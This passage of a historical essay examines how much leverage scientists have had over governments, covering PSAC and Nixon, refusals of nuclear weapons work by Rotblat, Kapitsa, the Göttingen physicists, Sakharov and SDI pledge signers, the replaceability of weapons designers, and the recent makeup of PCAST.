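PSAC deserves part of the credit for the treaty because its members helped bring about the moratorium and showed which kinds of test were easy to detect. By 1963, however, the stronger pressures came from the Cuban missile crisis, which had frightened both governments, and from Kennedy's desire to discourage China and other countries from building nuclear weapons.

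### Vietnam and missile defence

The Vietnam War strained relations between the White House and the universities that supplied most of PSAC's members. Wang writes that PSAC's scientists blamed faith in technological fixes for both wasteful weapons and misguided policies abroad. In early 1968 Kistiakowsky stopped advising the Pentagon to protest the war. He had been one of the best-connected scientists in Washington, but his departure had no visible effect on policy.

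The dispute over anti-ballistic missiles, which are meant to shoot down incoming warheads, did more damage to the committee. Many of its scientists doubted the missiles would work, because an attacker could add decoys and warheads for less than it would cost to intercept them. In January 1967 Johnson asked his current and former science advisers whether these missiles could defend the United States against a Soviet attack, and they told him no. Later that year his administration announced a smaller system anyway, which it said would protect the country against China.

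Nixon revised the plan in March 1969 to protect mainly American missile silos and named it Safeguard. This time scientists made their case in public. Bethe, Kistiakowsky and Herbert York, Livermore's first director, testified against the system to a Senate subcommittee. All three had left PSAC, but senators and reporters knew that they had spent years advising presidents on this subject.

The Pentagon struggled to name independent scientists who supported it. David Packard, the deputy defence secretary, said he had consulted Wolfgang Panofsky, a Stanford physicist and another former PSAC member. Panofsky then told the senators that the consultation had been a chance conversation at an airport, and that he opposed Safeguard.

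In August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 on an amendment to block Safeguard, and Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie in favour of the system. The scientists had come much closer to stopping missile defence with public testimony than they had with private advice in 1967. Earlier protests by residents near several planned missile sites and many senators' weariness with military spending also contributed to the close vote. The United States completed only one Safeguard site, which it shut down in 1976.

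### The supersonic transport

Most of the missile-defence witnesses were former advisers. Richard Garwin, a physicist at IBM who had helped design the first hydrogen device, was a sitting member of PSAC when he testified against another of Nixon's projects.

In early 1969 Garwin chaired a panel that reviewed the supersonic transport, an airliner Boeing was developing largely with federal money, for the White House. The panel recommended that the government stop funding the project, but Nixon decided to continue it, and his staff kept the report secret. In 1970 Garwin told Congress that the aircraft would be noisy and uneconomic. He relied on public information and did not disclose the report.

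Congress ended the aircraft's funding in March 1971. Environmental groups had campaigned hard against its noise and sonic booms, and many members of Congress disliked its cost, so Garwin's testimony was one influence among several. The White House released his panel's report that August, after campaigners sued for it.

Garwin held that he owed the president confidential advice but had not given up his right to speak as a citizen. He had a good case, since Congress was deciding whether to spend public money and the White House was withholding a relevant report. But the administration also had a reasonable complaint, because a president who expects his advisers to testify against him has a strong incentive to stop asking for their advice.

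### Why Nixon abolished the committee

After his re-election in November 1972, Nixon asked appointees across the government to offer their resignations. He accepted those of PSAC's members and did not replace them. In January 1973 he proposed abolishing the Office of Science and Technology, which supported the science adviser, and giving its civilian duties to the director of the National Science Foundation.

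The best-known explanation is that Nixon considered the scientists disloyal. He had reason to resent them after the disputes over missile defence and the supersonic transport. The timing fits less well, because he waited almost two years after losing the vote on the aircraft. He had also had time to appoint people he preferred, and could have kept changing the membership if he only wanted friendlier advice. AIP's membership list for 1971 to 1973 includes Daniel Moynihan, who had worked in Nixon's White House; Kenneth Olsen, who ran a computer company; and, in 1973, the physicist Luis Alvarez.

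Another explanation is that Nixon no longer needed the committee. In 1957 few people outside the armed services and the Atomic Energy Commission could assess a weapon for the president. By 1973 the Pentagon had its own research chief, a science board and a large technical staff, and Henry Kissinger's National Security Council staff handled arms control. These sources could answer most technical questions, but they were less useful as a check on the Pentagon because many of the experts worked for it.

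The plan of January 1973 also abolished the National Aeronautics and Space Council and the Office of Emergency Preparedness, though neither had embarrassed Nixon over missiles or airliners. He was concentrating decisions among a few trusted aides, which probably best explains the timing. PSAC would have lost influence even if its members had stayed silent. The public disputes help explain why nobody close to Nixon tried hard to save the committee.

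Eisenhower had valued PSAC because it let him question Strauss and the generals. Nixon saw less use for an independent check, and the committee could not make him keep one. Its members could reach Congress and the public only by speaking openly, which worked quite well on particular decisions but eroded the president's trust. Former members risked less than sitting ones because they had already left the committee.

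### Successors, and who sits on the council now

From 1973 the director of the National Science Foundation also served as science adviser, without a committee like PSAC. Congress restored a science office to the White House in 1976. In 1990 President George H. W. Bush created the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), and later presidents have re-established it by executive order. PCAST has no more formal power than PSAC had.

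Earlier councils mixed university scientists with technical leaders from industry. PCAST's *Public Meeting of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2024), the minutes of a meeting under President Biden, lists the mathematician Terence Tao, Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz, and Nvidia's chief scientist William Dally. *White House Announces PCAST Members* (Taylor, 2026) reports that 8 of the 15 people who served in President Trump's first term were university scientists and only 2 were chief executives.

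Trump re-established the council in January 2025. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Launches PCAST to Restore American Leadership* (2025) promised up to 24 members from industry, academia and government. But for 14 months he named only the co-chairs, David Sacks and Michael Kratsios. Before the first appointments, a group of House Democrats wrote to ask what the council was doing. Representative Valerie Foushee, in *Letter to Restore STEM Research Funding, Provide Transparency on PCAST*, noted that the administration's list of its scientific highlights for 2025 did not mention the council.

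Trump appointed the first 13 members in March 2026. Nearly all were current or former chief executives of technology companies, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Larry Ellison of Oracle. The only university scientist was John Martinis, a physicist who works on quantum computing. Goldman (2026), in *Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council*, points out that Trump left out Sam Altman and Elon Musk. None of the 13 came from OpenAI or Anthropic.

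Of the 13 members, Google co-founder Sergey Brin comes closest to being a working frontier AI researcher. PC Gamer's *Trump appoints Nvidia's Jensen Huang, AMD's Lisa Su, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg* calls him a current AI researcher, but he is also one of Google's largest shareholders, so his interests differ a good deal from those of its research staff. The White House said in March that it would appoint more members, so the balance could change.

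Critics objected mainly to conflicts of interest. In R&D World's *A science council without scientists*, Jennifer Jones of the Union of Concerned Scientists argues that nearly every member has a direct financial stake in the policies the council advises on. PSAC's members had interests too, since several worked for universities or companies with military contracts. But Bethe had designed nuclear weapons, so he could judge Livermore's claims, and Livermore didn't pay him. Someone like him is harder to find in AI because most people who have recently trained the largest models work for the companies that sell them.

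The council's advice on AI may soon matter more. In October 2026 the White House's AI task force commissioned a report on AI risk from the council (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The report is to cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of AI models. The task force has 120 days to finish its own work and plans to consult frontier AI developers. It may hear the views of researchers at these companies, but probably through their employers.

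## Comparing cases in which scientists refused weapons work

A few scientists in the United States, the Soviet Union and West Germany refused weapons work or said they would, but none of the best-known cases clearly slowed a weapons programme. By contrast, Szilard asked nobody to stop working in his 1945 petition, and the presidential advisers of the 1950s and 1960s had little work to withhold.

### Joseph Rotblat, 1944

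Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to Los Alamos with the British team in early 1944 because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from a 1985 article, he recalls that in March 1944 he heard General Groves say the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Late that year Rotblat learned that Germany had abandoned its project, and he asked to go home.

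Security officers responded by producing a thick file and accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. He showed that parts of the file were invented. The head of security admitted that it was worthless but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. They agreed on the cover story that he was worried about his wife in Poland, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

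OSTI's *Joseph Rotblat*, from a US government history of the Manhattan Project, calls Rotblat the only scientist to leave wartime Los Alamos for moral reasons. His biographer partly disagrees. In *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, Brown (2025) calls the departure "far more complicated" than Rotblat's 1985 account, though "no less noble". Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, reports Brown's argument that the project pushed Rotblat out. Groves was quarrelling with the British over French scientists who might share secrets in Paris. James Chadwick, who led the British team, could calm him by removing everyone who was not British, and Rotblat was still a Polish citizen. *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) also finds that some of Rotblat's papers contradict his account.

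Both explanations may be true, since Rotblat could have wanted to leave while his superior wanted him gone. Either way, he had no leverage over the bomb. He asked only for permission to leave, and Los Alamos had a whole group working on his speciality, the cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator. He was much harder to replace in Liverpool, where Chadwick wanted him back because nobody then in England knew more about cyclotrons.

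The order to keep quiet also meant that Rotblat's example could not spread. He later heard why others had stayed. Some wanted to see whether the bomb would work, some thought it would save American lives, and some feared for their careers. He thought most were content to let other people decide how to use their work.

### Pyotr Kapitsa, 1945–46

Kapitsa, a Soviet physicist, had already learned what his scarce skills could get him. In 1934, after 13 years of working in Cambridge, he visited home and the Soviet government stopped him from going back. Kozhevnikov (1991), in *Piotr Kapitza and Stalin's government*, recounts that Kapitsa said he could not continue his research without better equipment. The government built him an institute in Moscow and bought the equipment from his Cambridge laboratory, but it did not let him leave.

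In August 1945 Stalin put Lavrenti Beria, his feared security chief, in charge of a committee to build an atomic bomb. Kapitsa and Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific leader, were the only scientists among its nine members. Kapitsa wrote to Stalin in October and again in November, complaining that Beria was like a conductor who could not read the score and asking to leave the committee.

Stalin released Kapitsa in December. In August 1946 the government also removed him from his institute and from the agency he ran for producing industrial oxygen. He spent the next few years doing small experiments at his country house, and got his institute back only in 1955, after Stalin's death and Beria's fall.

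Kozhevnikov concludes from Kapitsa's letters that his offer to resign from the Soviet bomb project was probably a bid for more control. Kapitsa complained that he had "no power to do things my way", and he proposed that administrators' orders should need a scientist's signature. He also wanted the project to follow one route to the bomb, whereas Kurchatov was pursuing several at once. In a popular account, Kapitsa instead refused to build the bomb on principle. JTA's *Dr. Kapitsa Famed Jewish Scientist Reported Now Free in Russia* repeats this account, citing American scientists who had visited the Soviet Union.

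Kapitsa's letters to Stalin cannot prove that he had no moral doubts, because he was unlikely to confess them there. But he also gave detailed advice on building the bomb faster and more cheaply, which he would have had little reason to do if he were trying to obstruct it.

If Kozhevnikov is right, this is the closest any of these scientists came to bargaining with a threat to leave. It failed because Stalin already had both Kurchatov and a description of the American plutonium bomb from Klaus Fuchs. Stalin may also have distrusted Kapitsa. Kurchatov's notes from a January 1946 meeting with Stalin record a question about how useful Kapitsa's work was, and doubts about whether Kapitsa and three other leading physicists were working for the good of the country. The project tested a bomb in 1949 without Kapitsa.

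### The Göttingen declaration, 1957

In the mid-1950s West Germany's chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, wanted the country's new army to have nuclear weapons like its allies. *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project* (Kant, 2002) traces how the country's leading nuclear physicists came to oppose him. In November 1956 fourteen of them wrote privately to the defence minister, Franz Josef Strauss. He met them in January, and they agreed not to publish their concerns for the time being.

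On 5 April 1957 Adenauer told reporters that tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons were merely a development of artillery (quoted in *Kampf dem Atomtod*). A week later eighteen physicists published a reply, which explained that each tactical weapon was about as destructive as the Hiroshima bomb (English text in University of Göttingen, *The Manifesto*). They urged West Germany to give up nuclear weapons of every kind. All eighteen said they would refuse to help make, test or use such weapons, but promised to keep working on peaceful nuclear energy.

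The signatories included Otto Hahn, who co-discovered nuclear fission, and Werner Heisenberg. Ten of the twelve members of the government's working group on nuclear physics signed, according to the lists Kant prints. Krieger (1995) adds in *The Germans and the Nuclear Question* that nearly everyone who led civilian nuclear research in postwar Germany had worked on the wartime uranium project. It would have been very hard to start a German bomb project without these men.

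But the physicists were refusing bomb work that Adenauer's policy did not require. He had promised in 1954 not to produce nuclear weapons on West German soil, and the army was to get missiles whose warheads stayed in American custody (Schrafstetter, 2024, *The Long Shadow of the Past*). A British minister described the same arrangement to Parliament in April 1958 (Hansard, 1958). At most, the physicists' refusal made a later German bomb harder to build, which is how The Spectator interpreted it at the time (*Adenauer and the Gottingen Veto*, 1957).

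Adenauer met five of the declaration's signatories for several hours on 17 April, and wrote to the federal president that evening that the affair had been very unpleasant at home and abroad but now seemed settled. The group then decided to keep quiet until the September election to avoid appearing partisan. Adenauer's party and its Bavarian ally won an absolute majority, and parliament approved the weapons in March 1958. Time reported that 1,000 workers at the Henschel engineering plant had walked out in protest before the vote.

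By then the eighteen were divided. In May 1958 Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, who had drafted most of the declaration, published an article called "To live with the bomb", and several of the others thought he had changed sides. Karl Wirtz and a few more dropped out because they felt their nuclear research required them to stay neutral.

None of the eighteen seems to have suffered for signing. Lorenz (2011), in *Protest of the physicists*, finds that the declaration mostly helped their reputations, and that they were motivated by the politics of science funding and organisation as well as by moral responsibility. West Germany never built a bomb, but its 1954 promise not to, its allies' opposition and American protection are enough to explain that without the declaration.

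### Andrei Sakharov, 1958–1986

Sakharov was one of the main designers of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, and for ten years he objected to Soviet policy while continuing to work on weapons. In 1958 he calculated how many people fallout would eventually kill, and asked Kurchatov to persuade Khrushchev not to resume testing. Kurchatov tried but failed. In July 1961 Sakharov passed Khrushchev a note arguing against another round of tests. Khrushchev told him, in front of others, to leave politics to the politicians. Sakharov then helped design the 50-megaton bomb that the Soviet Union tested that October, the most powerful ever detonated.

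Sakharov continued weapons work because he still believed that the Soviet Union had to match American weapons. His usefulness seems to have protected him, since in 1962, less than a year after Khrushchev rebuked him, the government gave him its highest civilian honour for the third time. But he had no say over testing, and that September he failed again to stop a test that he thought merely duplicated another.

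Sakharov had more success when he suggested that the Soviet Union accept a partial test ban like the one it signed in 1963. By his account, the minister in charge of nuclear weapons passed the suggestion on and later told him it had been well received. But Western governments had already proposed such a ban, so at most Sakharov reminded Khrushchev of an offer that had become convenient to accept.

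In 1968 an essay by Andrei Sakharov on disarmament and intellectual freedom reached the West, and officials barred him from secret work. In January 1980, after he condemned the invasion of Afghanistan, they exiled him to the closed city of Gorky, and Mikhail Gorbachev did not let him return until December 1986. Kozhevnikov contrasts him with Kapitsa, who limited his complaints to science and science policy and so lasted longer within the system. Kapitsa did not support Sakharov's opinions, but he wrote to the head of the KGB asking that Sakharov be allowed to continue his research.

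The Soviet government lost little by excluding Sakharov from weapons work in 1968. It had two design laboratories, as the United States did, and had carried out the first full test of its hydrogen bomb 13 years earlier.

### The Strategic Defense Initiative pledge, 1985–86

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called for a defence that could destroy Soviet missiles in flight. The resulting research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative, offered money to universities as well as to weapons laboratories and military contractors. In 1985 physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois began circulating a pledge not to seek or accept this money. They argued that the system could not work as promised and would speed up the arms race.

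By May 1986 about 3,700 professors and senior researchers and 2,800 graduate students had signed. They included more than half of the faculty in the country's 20 leading physics departments.

The pledge did not leave the programme short of labour. Universities received only a small part of the money, and most of the work took place at laboratories and companies whose staff had not signed. Officials also said they had thousands of research proposals to choose from. Physicists who had never wanted the money gave up little by signing, so the number of signatories does not show how many gave up a grant.

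The organisers also aimed to deny the programme the prestige of well-known universities, which they thought officials wanted in order to impress Congress. They were trying to use expert authority, and the refusal served to show that the signatories were serious.

Congress did hold the programme back, providing about $2.75 billion for 1986, roughly a quarter less than Reagan had requested. But it settled that budget in late 1985, while the organisers were still collecting signatures, and many members worried about the deficit and about breaking the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. The government dropped the programme's original goal after the Cold War without having built the shield. Technical difficulty and the Soviet collapse explain that better than the pledge does.

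### What the refusals achieved

| Case | Who refused, and what share of the able people | Aim | State's response | Did the programme slow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotblat, 1944 | One of a couple of thousand staff at Los Alamos | To leave | Let him go, on condition of silence | No sign of it |
| Kapitsa, 1945–46 | One of two scientists on the governing committee | Probably more control over the project | Released him, then removed him from his other main posts | No sign of it |
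| Göttingen, 1957 | 18 physicists, including 10 of 12 in the government's working group | No nuclear weapons for West Germany | Met them, then went ahead | No; the policy did not need their work |
| Sakharov, 1958–1986 | One leading designer, who kept working until 1968 | Fewer tests, later wider reform | Ignored most appeals, then barred and exiled him | No |
| Strategic Defense Initiative, 1985–86 | About 6,500 academics, but few people at the weapons laboratories | To stop or discredit the programme | Relied on other researchers | Congress cut its budget, mainly for other reasons |

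The share of people refusing did not decide the outcome in these cases. The Göttingen physicists and the American academics had the largest shares and got the most public attention, but neither group stopped anything. Most of the people who could work on missile defence had not signed the pledge, and the West German government needed no bomb designers. No refusal in the table was large enough for the bargaining model to predict that a project would stop, so these cases cannot show that a large enough refusal would fail.

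Timing explains less than one might expect about whether a refusal changes a weapons project. Scientists should have the most leverage before a weapon works, yet Rotblat left the Manhattan Project seven months before the first test, Kapitsa left the Soviet project more than three years before its first test, and neither departure changed either project. Each man acted alone and could be replaced. Timing may matter more for how a government treats its critics. The Soviet state tolerated Sakharov's private appeals while it still relied on him for new designs, and excluded him later. But in 1968 he had also published abroad for the first time, which would have angered the authorities whenever he did it.

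The best predictor of whether these scientists got what they asked for is whether powerful politicians already wanted it. Sakharov is the most useful case because he made several requests of the same government. It rejected his appeals against nuclear tests that Khrushchev wanted, but took up the partial test ban when Khrushchev had his own reasons to sign one. Kapitsa's record is similar. In 1943 he asked for authority over the oxygen industry, which the war effort needed, and Stalin's government created an agency for him within weeks. When he asked for authority over Beria's atomic bomb project, he lost his place on it.

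A weakness of this explanation is that it is easy to decide afterwards that politicians wanted whatever they ended up doing. It also gives the scientists little credit, as does the old suspicion about expert advice that Haas noted.

Five cases are too few to settle how much leverage scientists gain by refusing weapons work, and these five are well known partly because the people involved were famous or suffered for what they did. Many other scientists have refused without publicity. A government might also drop a plan because it expects its scientists to refuse, and such a case would probably never become well known. The scientists' aims also differ too much for a simple count of wins and losses. Rotblat, for example, asked to leave the Manhattan Project and was allowed to. All five cases involved governments, and a company facing a protest like the one over Google's Maven contract in 2018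 may find it easier to give up the work.

### Did the bomb save Soviet physics?

Scientists may have won more when they were defending science itself. At a meeting in August 1948, the followers of Trofim Lysenko, who rejected modern genetics, took over Soviet biology with Stalin's backing. Officials then planned a similar meeting on physics for March 1949. According to Kozhevnikov, the planned meeting was turning into a revolt by university physicists against those at the Academy of Sciences, and the targets included Kapitsa and the theorist Lev Landau. The organisers postponed the meeting and never held it.

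In the best-known version, Beria asked Kurchatov whether relativity and quantum mechanics contradicted Marxism. Kurchatov replied that there would be no bomb without them. Stalin then told Beria to leave the physicists in peace, because they could always shoot them later.

The dates support the story, because the meeting was due five months before the first Soviet test, when a purge would have been most disruptive. Landau was also doing calculations for the bomb. Stalin had more reason to spare physics than genetics, because the bomb required modern physics, whereas Lysenko had promised him better harvests without genetics.

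The evidence for the conversations is much weaker, because it consists of recollections passed on long afterwards. Kozhevnikov says only that Kurchatov "probably" intervened. The Academy's physicists also had other protection. Its president, Sergei Vavilov, was to give the main speech, and his first draft did not criticise any Soviet physicist by name, although he made later versions harsher under pressure. A well-connected physicist could sometimes protect colleagues even without a bomb project, as Kapitsa did when he got Landau out of prison in 1939, before the Soviet Union had one.

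The bomb probably helped to save Soviet physics, but it is much less certain that Kurchatov's warning decided the matter. Even if it did, he was asking for something Stalin also needed, since physicists who could use quantum mechanics freely would build the weapon sooner. The physicists kept their theories and many kept their posts, but they gained no say over how many bombs the Soviet Union built or what it did with them.

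## Interviews and an experiment on how replaceable weapons designers are

Kurchatov's reported warning to Beria carried weight only if the Soviet Union could not easily find other physicists to build its bomb. Two very different studies have examined how hard weapons designers are to replace. In one, two sociologists interviewed designers about their skills. In the other, done much earlier, an American weapons laboratory asked newly qualified physicists without access to secrets to design a weapon, to see how far they would get.

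### MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviews

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that it is only partly true that nuclear weapons cannot be uninvented because the physics is in textbooks. In their view, designers also depend on tacit knowledge, which would die out if designing stopped and nobody trained successors. A country that later wanted the weapons back would then have to reinvent much of what it had once known. They suggested that a gap of about two generations might be long enough for this to happen.

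The two sociologists interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of weapons laboratories, mostly Los Alamos and Livermore. MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), which reprints the study, names most of the interviewees and dates the interviews to 1989–1991. Neither man had a security clearance, so they asked how designers worked and avoided asking about the features of particular weapons.

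The designers said that even their best computer programs left out some of the physics. They counted a prediction as "pretty good" if a test came within 25% of it. Experienced designers used their judgement to decide which results to believe, and they taught that judgement to younger colleagues by working alongside them. One designer had tried to put this knowledge into a classified textbook but could not.

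A new designer with the right background in physics needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One interviewee thought the country had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, down from a peak of eighty around 1976. Another put the total at about seventy. In the bargaining model's terms, designers were a small pool that the government could enlarge only slowly.

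These witnesses had an obvious interest in seeming irreplaceable. Many opposed a ban on nuclear testing, and one of the main arguments against a ban was that designers lose their judgement without tests. The interviewees included Harold Agnew and Roger Batzel, former directors of Los Alamos and Livermore, who had gone to the White House in 1978 to talk President Jimmy Carter out of a complete test ban. Agnew later claimed they had changed Carter's mind. Mother Jones' *Bomb Tribe* (1995) describes designers and their Pentagon allies still pressing for new weapons projects after the Cold War. MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves suggest taking some of the testimony with "a pinch of salt".

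But some interviewees took the other side. Carson Mark, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, wrote to Carter in 1978 with Norris Bradbury and Richard Garwin to say that the existing weapons could stay reliable without tests. Ray Kidder of Livermore made a similar case to Congress in 1987. According to MacKenzie and Spinardi, laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny that tacit knowledge mattered. Nor did the computing specialists, who had some reason to talk up their programs.

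Weapons designers probably do need judgement, since people with opposite interests agreed on this. The numbers are less reliable, because they are guesses by insiders, who also decided who counted as a good designer. Most of the interviewees had spent their careers on advanced weapons with small margins for error, so they may overestimate how much judgement a simpler weapon requires.

### How other countries acquired the skill

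The study also used historical evidence, which depends less on what designers say about themselves. In May 1942 Oppenheimer thought about six theorists could solve the bomb's theoretical problems. The physicist Eugene Wigner told Teller that designing it would be easy once the nuclear material was available. But by 1945 Los Alamos had around 3,000 technical staff, according to MacKenzie and Spinardi, whose count is higher than Wellerstein's estimate.

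The Soviet team started with Fuchs's detailed description of the American plutonium bomb but still took about four years to test a copy, slightly longer than the Manhattan Project had taken. Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, asked for 70 people and eventually needed many times that number. Britain had more than 20 scientists who had worked at Los Alamos. In 1944, its planners expected to need fewer than 400 staff for all their atomic research, but by early 1952 the programme employed more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers.

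These delays make weapons design look harder than it was, because both countries also had to build the plants that made the nuclear material. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that they cannot separate the two causes of delay. Livermore is better evidence about design, since it could use American nuclear material and read Los Alamos's files. Its first three tests, in 1953 and 1954, were all disappointing. But Livermore had chosen not to copy Los Alamos's designs, so the failures reflect its ambition as much as its inexperience.

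The best evidence against the sociologists is that the first tests by other countries all seem to have worked. As far as historians know, France and China succeeded without anyone who had designed a nuclear weapon before. Capable people can evidently work out the skill again if their government gives them enough time and money, even though it may be hard to write down.

States also seem to prefer training their own scientists to hiring foreign experts. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, finds that states with successful programmes almost never recruited foreigners for important work. They trained their own scientists, often sending the first generation to civilian nuclear laboratories abroad. Five South African laboratory heads, for example, trained at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. After 1991 Western governments feared that unemployed Soviet weapons scientists would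 sell their skills to countries that wanted a bomb, but there was no mass exodus.

A government that can wait several years therefore has little need to bargain with any particular designer, though experienced people still save it time. Carrigan describes how Iranian engineers probably lost weeks to a simple assembly fault that someone with practical experience could have warned them about.

### The Nth Country Experiment

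In the early 1960s American officials called the spread of nuclear weapons the "Nth country problem", because they did not know which country would be next or how many would follow. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. The weapons laboratory at Livermore decided to find out whether a few physicists could design a usable weapon without secret information.

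According to the National Security Archive (2025), which has published the surviving documents, the laboratory started the experiment in the spring of 1964 with David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. All three had received their doctorates in 1964, and the work required several subjects that none of them had studied. They were to produce a credible design for a weapon that, in small numbers, would give a small country more influence abroad.

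The physicists could read only unclassified literature. Livermore's staff ran calculations and experiments for them, but only at their request. They communicated with the supervising committee only in writing, because a committee member's surprised expression might have told them they were on the right track.

Livermore planned the experiment to last one year, but it took three and ended in April 1967 with an imaginary test. *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969) estimates the total effort at about three person-years, almost half of it spent on the final report and other paperwork.

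Officials judged the experiment a success. The State Department notified staff that the three men had achieved "a workable nuclear weapons design". James Frank, a senior Livermore designer who edited the reports, told Dobson that the weapon would have produced an explosion of the same order of magnitude as the one at Hiroshima. Dobson repeated this to a journalist more than 30 years later.

Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, doubts that the evidence supports this verdict. Officials blacked out most of the technical assessment before releasing it. In what remains, two Livermore reviewers write that the laboratory's calculations did not match the physicists' figures and that confidence in the predicted yield was unwarranted. Wellerstein suspects the weapon would have produced a few kilotons at most, though he calls this a hunch.

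Even a complete success would have covered only part of the work of building a bomb. Dobson and colleagues explain that Livermore left out the production of nuclear material and "ruled out" problems of engineering and fabrication. An appendix to the 1967 report gave a typical cost of $60 million for the production plant, which would need several hundred staff. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, says a country's basic needs include chemists, specialists in materials and electronics, and institutions that can manage a large construction project. The Soviet and British teams had much of their difficulty in these same areas.

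Frank placed the three men in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates and doubted that just any three could have done the same. They also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, and they had two decades of published research that the wartime physicists lacked.

The experiment is fairly good evidence that some of the knowledge behind the physicists' wartime leverage was no longer scarce by the mid-1960s. It is much weaker evidence that the designers Livermore then employed were replaceable, because the government wanted far more advanced weapons from them. The three physicists in the experiment saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without testing. Selden later joined Livermore's design staff.

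### How the laboratories reduced their dependence on individuals

Over several decades the laboratories codified part of their senior designers' knowledge, most importantly in computer programs, so the government did not have to replace those designers all at once. During the war, teams had done the calculations on mechanical calculators. By the 1980s a single program might contain a million lines of code, and the laboratories would not use a new one until it could reproduce the results of earlier tests. A young designer who ran such a program therefore benefited from the work of people who had retired long before.

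The laboratories' records of past tests, which numbered more than a thousand in the United States by 1992, served a similar purpose. Together, the programs and records enlarged the pool of people who could design weapons and may have reduced the minimum number needed. But people still had to choose what to calculate and decide whether to believe the answer. AI companies hope to automate some of that judgement as well.

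Livermore's existence also weakened the position of anyone at Los Alamos who thought of refusing work, because the government could take it to Livermore instead. Each laboratory could also check the other's designs, which is very useful to a government that cannot judge its experts' claims by itself. Washington Monthly recounts that Livermore reviewed a Los Alamos warhead at the end of the Cold War and wrongly advised against building it, which caused great offence. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson told the magazine that when he wanted to hear what was wrong with a Livermore project, he asked people at Los Alamos.

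Gusterson (2005) distinguishes three generations of weapons scientists. The founders invented the field as they went along and were often famous. Their Cold War successors did more routine work, and the third generation learned mainly through simulation. Over time, training became longer and more formal, and individual designers became less well known.

Designers still learned by apprenticeship after these changes. Younger designers took their results to colleagues who had experience with tests and who questioned them closely. One designer told Gusterson that perhaps one proposal in twenty reached the test schedule, and that he had seen men cry over how their ideas were received. Because judgement was partly shared by the group, no single departure would have destroyed it, but it could fade if a whole generation left without successors.

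### The end of testing and the loss of Fogbank

The United States carried out its last nuclear test of the Cold War era in September 1992. After that, designers could no longer check their predictions against an explosion, and newcomers could not earn a reputation by correctly predicting a test's result. The government replaced testing with stockpile stewardship, a programme of inspections, laboratory experiments and computer simulations to keep the existing weapons working.

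Gusterson's article *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*, published by the Institute for Advanced Study, explains that the laboratories received some of the world's most powerful supercomputers to simulate tests. Yet senior managers repeatedly told him that the weapons' reliability ultimately depended on expert judgement. Ending tests therefore made the remaining experienced designers more valuable, at least for a time. Slate's *When Knowledge Is an Endangered Thing* (2005) described a Los Alamos thermonuclear designer as "something of a rarity".

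Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, and Christopher Henke later interpreted stewardship as an effort to repair weapons experts' credibility as well as maintain the weapons. Their account suggests that designers had to work to keep their authority after testing ended. Sims's job gave him unusual access, but it also meant he was studying his own employer.

The laboratories had worked without tests before, during the moratorium of 1958 to 1961. Older interviewees recalled that people began to trust their calculations too much, especially after some senior staff left. When testing resumed, an explosion showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated how ageing affected many of their weapons. This is better evidence than the designers' general remarks about judgement, because it concerns a specific mistake that a test exposed. But it is not clear that the people who left would have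 caught it.

In 1993 Los Alamos brought together 22 leading current and former staff to discuss its future. Several worried that colleagues would approve untested weapons on very little evidence. One expected plenty of volunteers, especially if they were certifying their own designs or wanted to please someone in Washington. The participants also discussed whether the country should stop designing and certifying weapons if it could not test them. This was an odd idea to raise if they only wanted to protect their jobs, but it was also a dramatic way to argue for more tests.

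The clearest case of lost skill involved production workers. Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in the W76, a warhead for submarine missiles. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee made Fogbank until the late 1980s. When the government decided around 2000 to refurbish the warheads, it found that the plant had kept few records of the process and that almost everyone who knew how to make the material had retired or left. Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office, reported in 2009 that the resulting problems had delayed the work by at least a year. The government spent $69 million solving them.

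Engineers at Los Alamos later worked out that the original staff had not fully understood why their process succeeded. Better records might not have prevented the problem, because nobody could have written down the missing fact. Fogbank is good evidence for MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument that a country can lose such skills. It also shows that a rich government can get them back, since the first refurbished warheads reached the Navy in early 2009.

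The former Fogbank workers gained no leverage from this, because the government did not know that it needed their knowledge until most of them had gone, and they had no reason to know it either. Losing one skill also falls far short of losing the weapons. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as only one part of dismantling a weapons complex, which also means unravelling its materials and institutions.

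### The laboratory directors and the test ban

The 1963 treaty had left underground testing legal, and campaigners spent the next three decades trying to ban it. In 1992 Congress imposed a nine-month moratorium but allowed up to 15 further tests before a permanent stop in 1996. The weapons laboratories wanted to carry out some of those tests, but President Bill Clinton extended the moratorium in July 1993.

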